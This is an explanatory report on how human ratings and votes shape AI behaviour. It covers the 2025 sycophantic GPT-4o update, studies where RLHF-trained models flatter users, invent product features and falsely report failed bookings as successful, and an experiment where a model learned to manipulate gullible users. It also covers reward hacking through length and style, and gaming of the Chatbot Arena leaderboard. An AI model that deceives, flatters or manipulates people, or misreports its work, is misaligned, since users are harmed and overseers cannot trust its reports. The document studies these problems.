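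In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

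Raters usually judge a response straight after reading it, when persuasion is strongest, so its later fading offers little protection in training. If people reward the number of claims regardless of accuracy, a reward model trained on their choices will do the same. Limiting length might help, since it removed the AI's lead, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether it helped people tell true claims from false ones.

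The experiments don't show that RLHF made these models persuasive, because the researchers told the models to persuade. The participants were also giving opinions about policy, which have no reference answer, and nobody paid them to look for errors. On the QuALITY questions, Wen and colleagues' raters had a text to check and a bonus for accuracy, which might have made them harder to fool, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

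## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had trained it partly on the reactions of ordinary users, and the users who tried it before release had liked it.

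Most of the public information about the update comes from two posts by OpenAI. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" on his blog, but compared the longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

### What OpenAI added to the reward

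OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, it tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them. The company uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The finished model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changes to memory, which is what the model retains about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

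Adding a new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid reply scores higher by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

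OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its posts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

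OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. It looked at thumbs up and down, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the new reward signal also used thumbs up and down, so a model that had learned to get thumbs up would do well on the test whether or not its advice had improved.

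Expert testers were less happy with the update. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought this model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had given no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

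OpenAI had to choose between favorable test results and a vague objection from a few experts. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The experts were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight such doubts deserve.

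### The withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

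User feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. A thumbs up rates a single reply, but people who use a model for several days can notice that it praises everything. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The company promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. Other changes included an optional early test phase for interested users and public announcements of even small updates. Neither post gives figures for how sycophantic the model was before the update, during it or after the rollback.

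### Ratings before consequences

Users normally rate a reply when they read it. If someone asks whether to confront their boss and gets an enthusiastic yes, the reply may feel helpful at once, but the consequences come days later. By then the person may not connect the consequences with the reply, and nothing prompts them to change the rating. This is a form of partial observability, because the rater can't see the reply's later effects when rating it.

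*Machine Bullshit* examined a shopping assistant with this problem. Customers could see the prices of three products but had to ask the assistant about other features. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant's data didn't specify the screen type for two of the sets. The model told the customer this before RLHF, but afterward it wrote that both sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". A customer could be happy with that answer until the television arrived and turned out not to have an OLED screen.

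The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted and counted how often it claimed that the cheapest product had it. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

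The researchers also estimated what the model believed, using the probabilities it assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts reliably, rather than become confused about them. Paltering (misleading with true statements) also became more harmful. It reduced the value customers got from their choice by an estimated 0.89 on the study's scale, up from 0.49.

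In this research, the language model o3-mini labelled which language was misleading. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 people, its labels matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, although people often disagreed with one another. The paper attributes the satisfaction scores to "evaluators" and doesn't specify alongside the result whether they were people or models. The rise in satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence about real customers than the rise in false claims is about the assistant, because the product data showed which claims were false.

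The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also tested a remedy. Evaluators saw a simulation of the consequences before giving a rating. Models trained this way served users significantly better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. The method depends on a believable simulation, which is fairly easy to produce for a purchase. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages, as they do with most personal advice.

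### Singling out susceptible users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users played by other language models, and trained it on the ratings after each round of conversations.

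They used four kinds of conversation, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds:

- **Therapy:** users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking a trip:** the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
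- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users in this simulation enjoyed the experience and then rated it higher.
- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues also divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. Background descriptions portrayed one group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave the others ordinary advice. Training favours this because a model that distinguishes between the groups can get good ratings from both.

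Average ratings would hardly reveal the problem. If 2% of users approve 80% of replies instead of 40%, overall approval rises by less than one percentage point. But 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would have been 10 million people. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are susceptible. The descriptions also made susceptible users easier to identify than they would be in most real conversations, and Williams and colleagues describe their advice scenario as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on ratings can teach a model if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users.

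Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

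### Do people prefer agreement?

The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real people also reward it, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements that Anthropic had gathered to train its models. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the results to predict which reply the person had chosen.

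Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model, on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The 95% figure probably overstates the reward model's preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details,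 while each agreeable reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Crowd workers also usually chose corrections with explanations over the agreeable replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't search the internet, and they hadn't asked the question themselves. A user who already holds the misconception might be harder to persuade.

A later study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), analysed three existing collections of human judgements and found a weaker preference for agreement than this research might suggest. The researchers point out that agreement is often the right response, for example when the user's claim is correct. They used a language model to rate how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched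 the majority human label 92% of the time.

| Source of the judgements | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

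The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. They also report that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred replies in four datasets.

However, one of their results suggests the opposite. When users of Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points, larger than for any other type of claim in the paper's main comparison. For the same type of claim, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Personal conversations were also a particular concern after the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

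In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a conjecture about why user feedback might be worse. People tend to favour replies that match their own beliefs. If the person who asks the question also rates the reply, any misconception in the question will also affect the rating, whereas an independent rater may not share it. The 23.4-point difference is consistent with this conjecture, but the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, whom Anthropic asked to judge as if they had written the requests, had a larger preference for agreement overall.

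### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the effect for the ideal form of penalised training used in the invented example at the start. Suppose that a user makes a false claim and that the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its replies. Let M_agree be the average of exp(reward/β) over the replies that agree, M_correct the average over those that don't, and M_all the average over all replies. Then:

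change in p = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

For example, let p be 20% and β be 0.1. If every agreeing reply scores 0.1 points more than every correction, p rises to about 40%. If every correction scores 0.1 points more, p falls to about 8%. If the model never agrees with the false claim, p is 0 and this kind of training can't raise it.

It also matters how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. Suppose that nine out of ten corrections are clumsy and raters choose agreement over them 55% of the time, while the tenth is so good that they choose agreement over it only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins exactly half of all comparisons, so training might seem likely to leave sycophancy unchanged. But in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one reply wins, so the average lead of agreement is:

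0.9 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −0.11

Light training on the raters' judgements would reduce sycophancy, even though for nine out of ten corrections, raters chose agreement more often than not. This is one reason to include well-explained corrections in the comparisons. Well-explained corrections also did much better than bare ones with the Claude 2 reward model.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample made replies more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic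 on the others, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is β × log(M_agree/M_correct), or zero if this is negative. In the example where p doubles, it is 0.1 points, just enough to cancel the advantage of agreement. They did not test this penalty, but they cite earlier research by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. A developer would need to know which claims are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. A model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

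### Other causes and remedies

Human ratings are only one source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and the imitation of example replies probably contributed. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's preferences and to repeat a user's mistakes. The reward model did not penalise the existing sycophancy strongly enough for training to remove it.

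Its effects also depended on the method. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the team measured. The team got better results by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it. In a test with a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of replies on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic after the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

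Replacing people with model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement, and one set favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model separately on criteria for 20 values and on criteria for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with criteria for the values, 36.9% with criteria for their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The differences were small, although the team had chosen values that were likely to cause sycophancy. Criteria for randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

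Memory can also make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users whose claims were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing a paragraph about the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect. The effect of the user's own description fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated it from the message, so developers may be able to limit the problem by controlling when a model sees such information.

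The same test suggests that sycophancy is not inevitable. When models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it. These rates are not estimates for real conversations, and a low rate doesn't prove that a model responds well. The test contained no claims that were simply correct, so a model that disagreed with every user would have got a perfect score.

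## A public leaderboard built on users' votes

Users' votes also determine public rankings of models. In April 2023 researchers opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. AI companies cite the resulting leaderboard as evidence of quality, and some have entered models designed to do well on it. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

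### From votes to ratings

A visitor can type any question and vote for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters' standards have risen over the years. The ratings wouldn't show such a rise, because each vote only compares two answers.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies reward models. Here each model gets one score, fitted to all its wins and losses, so the site can rank two models that have never met if they have faced common opponents. It uses the scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

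P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site gives less weight to votes on pairs that it shows often, so that frequent appearances don't distort the ratings. It also calculates a margin of error for each rating, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own.

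To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of the site's comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. They agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% of the time in comparisons with one of the weaker models and 90% with the other.

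Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, though some disagreement is unavoidable because many questions have no single right answer. The voters' lapses helped the weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles according to the voters, but in 87% and 89% according to the two students.

### The Llama 4 entry

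In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. An experimental version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one Meta released to the public. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

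Meta had openly labelled its entry experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes, despite its headline, that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta hadn't pointed out that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. The company said it had entered a version optimised for chat and that it experiments with many versions.

In a response of 8 April, quoted by Willison, the operators wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They promised to update the policy and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta's entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these battles, with frequent emoticons.

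The operators also added the public version. Neowin reported that it ranked below months-old rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published battles can't show how much of the experimental version's success came from its style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues had collected about 5,800 battles between January and March, including the models' answers about their identity. Google had 10 private variants in the same period, and academic labs had none. Companies could see their variants' scores and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. The researchers had no access to those scores, so they couldn't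 tell whether Meta had entered its highest scorer.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. It says that every company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January. LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the policy hadn't made this clear.

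The two sides also disagreed about data. A company can collect the user's question whenever its model takes part in a battle, so companies whose models appear more often get more training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from either company took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for users.

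LMArena also objects that the paper puts the share of open models at 8.8%, and says the true figure is 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

To test how training on Arena data affects performance, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates against Llama-3.1-8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

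LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the leaderboard. The improvement also isn't necessarily gaming, since users benefit when a model gets better at the questions they ask. But Arena's questions are an unusual sample. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Also, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

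Retired models can also distort the rankings, because they keep ratings based on old questions while the mix of questions changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, for example, the share of questions that weren't in English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. In a simulation with four models, retiring one midway through a change in the questions altered the position of all four. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

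### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a company's published rating even if it tests 27 equally good variants. Each variant's measured rating differs from its true rating by a random error, and the company publishes the variant with the highest measured rating. Each error has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors above zero, so the chance that at least one of 27 is that high is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be 2.0 standard errors above the true rating.

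ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, gives the leader in mid-November 2026 a rating of 1526, plus or minus 10 points, after 4,273 votes. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 5.1 points. It would be about 10.5 points after 1,000 votes, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best over its true rating | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 4,273 votes each |
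|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 | 11 |

A gain of 10 points means winning only 51.4% of votes instead of 50%. But in the same week, only 6 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a lucky variant could pass several models that were just as good.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each rating has a margin of about 20 points. But the argument about selection depends on this kind of random variation, so the reply doesn't refute it.

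The size of the effect is more doubtful. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These can't both follow from the same assumptions, because the first requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the table gives about 14.

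LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If a variant gains 10 points by luck in its first 4,000 votes, only about 2 of those points remain after another 16,000 votes.

But new votes don't remove real differences in how much people like the variants. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model. The versions had done about equally well in internal tests, but scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena sees no harm in choosing the better one, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In another post, LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when such tests help models suit millions of people's preferences. Choosing the variant people prefer is reasonable if they prefer it because it is more useful. If they prefer it because they miss its errors, the company will choose a worse model, and more votes will confirm the choice.

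### Gaming by a company and by a model

When a company picks the luckiest of its variants or enters a special version, its staff are gaming the leaderboard and know which model they are submitting. The leaderboard's operators can prohibit this or require companies to disclose it. In reward hacking, a model may instead pick up tricks during training that nobody at the company wanted or noticed.

A company may also train on Arena votes, as Wen and colleagues did in one of their experiments, and end up with several variants that have learned to hide their errors to different degrees. If it then enters the variant that wins the most votes, it may unknowingly select the most misleading one. A rule that the tested and released models must be identical would have exposed Meta's special version, but it would not reveal this selection of a misleading model.

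### Length, formatting and confidence

An answer can win votes without being correct by flattering the user or by being long. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied RLHF in three settings and found that models increased their reward largely by writing longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the starting models.

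Raters may penalize short answers more than false ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people to compare answers with deliberate flaws, and the raters judged factual errors less harshly than bad grammar or answers that were too short.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that were more or less assertive and asked annotators to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors the annotators perceived, so asking raters to mark errors separately doesn't fully remove the bias. Overall preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual ones. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

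The influence of style on Chatbot Arena votes became a pressing question in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's head-to-head comparisons and found that its answers used many lists and line breaks. It also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger rival, refused too many requests.

The operators responded with "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. They added terms for style to the formula that predicts votes. With length alone, it becomes:

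log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The site estimates γ together with the models' strengths. This is possible because the same two models meet many times, and their answers differ in length by varying amounts. If a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long, γ is positive. Further terms count headings, bold text and lists.

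As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.6 and two models are equally strong, but one always writes twice as much as the other. The length term is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so the wordier model wins 55% of votes. Its ordinary rating would be about 35 points higher, but style control would make the two ratings equal.

Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

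The correction has limits, some of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Answer lengths were not assigned at random, and explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then subtract some of the credit the model earned. Style control also corrects only for the features it measures. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later added controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, but cautioned that a positive tone may also be correlated with quality.

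Style control can't recover information that the votes don't contain. If two models write in the same style but one invents its sources, voters who don't check the sources will choose each model equally often, and the two will get the same rating with or without style control.

### Rules and measurements in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, closes the gap in the rules that the Llama 4 episode exposed. To list a model shortly before its public release, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Pre-release scores count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and the site keeps a public list of retired models.

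Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, but the 2026 rules include neither change.

The leaderboard is also now a business. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to companies in the industry it ranks, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. However, it has published its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the rankings.

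New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since May 2026 the site has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the formula, as it does for style.

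According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Arena's main text leaderboard had collected more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models by August 2026, and that year Arena began to measure factual accuracy as well as preference. The new measure extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them, which addresses errors that voters overlook, at least where a claim can be checked.

A leaderboard for agents, launched in June, uses signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. An index introduced in October measures unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures need correcting too. Until 30 September, one of them credited models for fixing a mistake after a user complained but not for getting the task right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score.

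## What expert judgement costs when professional work is graded

Users' votes cost a leaderboard almost nothing, but few users would check a spreadsheet's formulas before voting. A developer who wants to know whether a model does professional work well has to pay professionals to judge it. OpenAI did this in 2025 for GDPval, a test built from the work of 44 occupations, and published how long the judging took and how often the judges agreed.

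### Nine comparisons per task

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished product, such as a report, a slide deck or a design file, and often some reference files. The 220 published tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes each.

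Other experts from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained the ranking in detail. The team ran each of seven models three times on each task, and three experts compared each result with the human version. Each model therefore had nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. Experts could sometimes guess which model they were judging, since Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

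A comparison took over an hour on average. Experts grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which costs $86 at median wages for these occupations. At that price, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000, and doing the same for seven models would cost almost $1.2 million. This estimate is rough, because experts probably work faster when they see a task again, but people this experienced usually earn more than the median.

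Reviewing a model's work also uses up much of the time the model saves. Suppose a professional asks a model for a finished product, reviews it, and does the task by hand unless the model's version is better than a human one. If the model's version is better in a share w of cases, the expected time is:

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional and won 39% of its comparisons. The average total is therefore 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed work by hand. That is about 360 minutes, 11% less than doing all the work by hand. If reviews took no time, the saving would be 38%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so trying it first took longer than working by hand. The calculation underestimates the models' usefulness, because work can be usable without being better than a professional's.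 When other experts reviewed work that had lost GPT-5 a comparison, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts, and 65.7% between experts and an automatic grader based on GPT-5. A grader who called every comparison a tie without examining the work would get at least 50%.

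Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A grader who always preferred the human version would have matched most experts' verdicts on GPT-4o. As models approach professional standards, experts have more trouble deciding which version is better. In the second look at GPT-5's losses, 23% of the ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

The automatic grader agreed with experts less when it judged work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues made the grader public to save others money but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

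Physicians disagree about as much as GDPval's graders do. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements. Typically two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who ignored the response and ticked "met" at random at that rate would disagree on only 35% of cases.

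Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation, 81.8%, came from how physicians judged particular cases, rather than from the physician or the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases would help only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

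HealthBench reported 55% to 75% agreement, both between two physicians and between a physician and a model grader. Disagreement at this level is also normal in medicine without AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of certain borderline ones.

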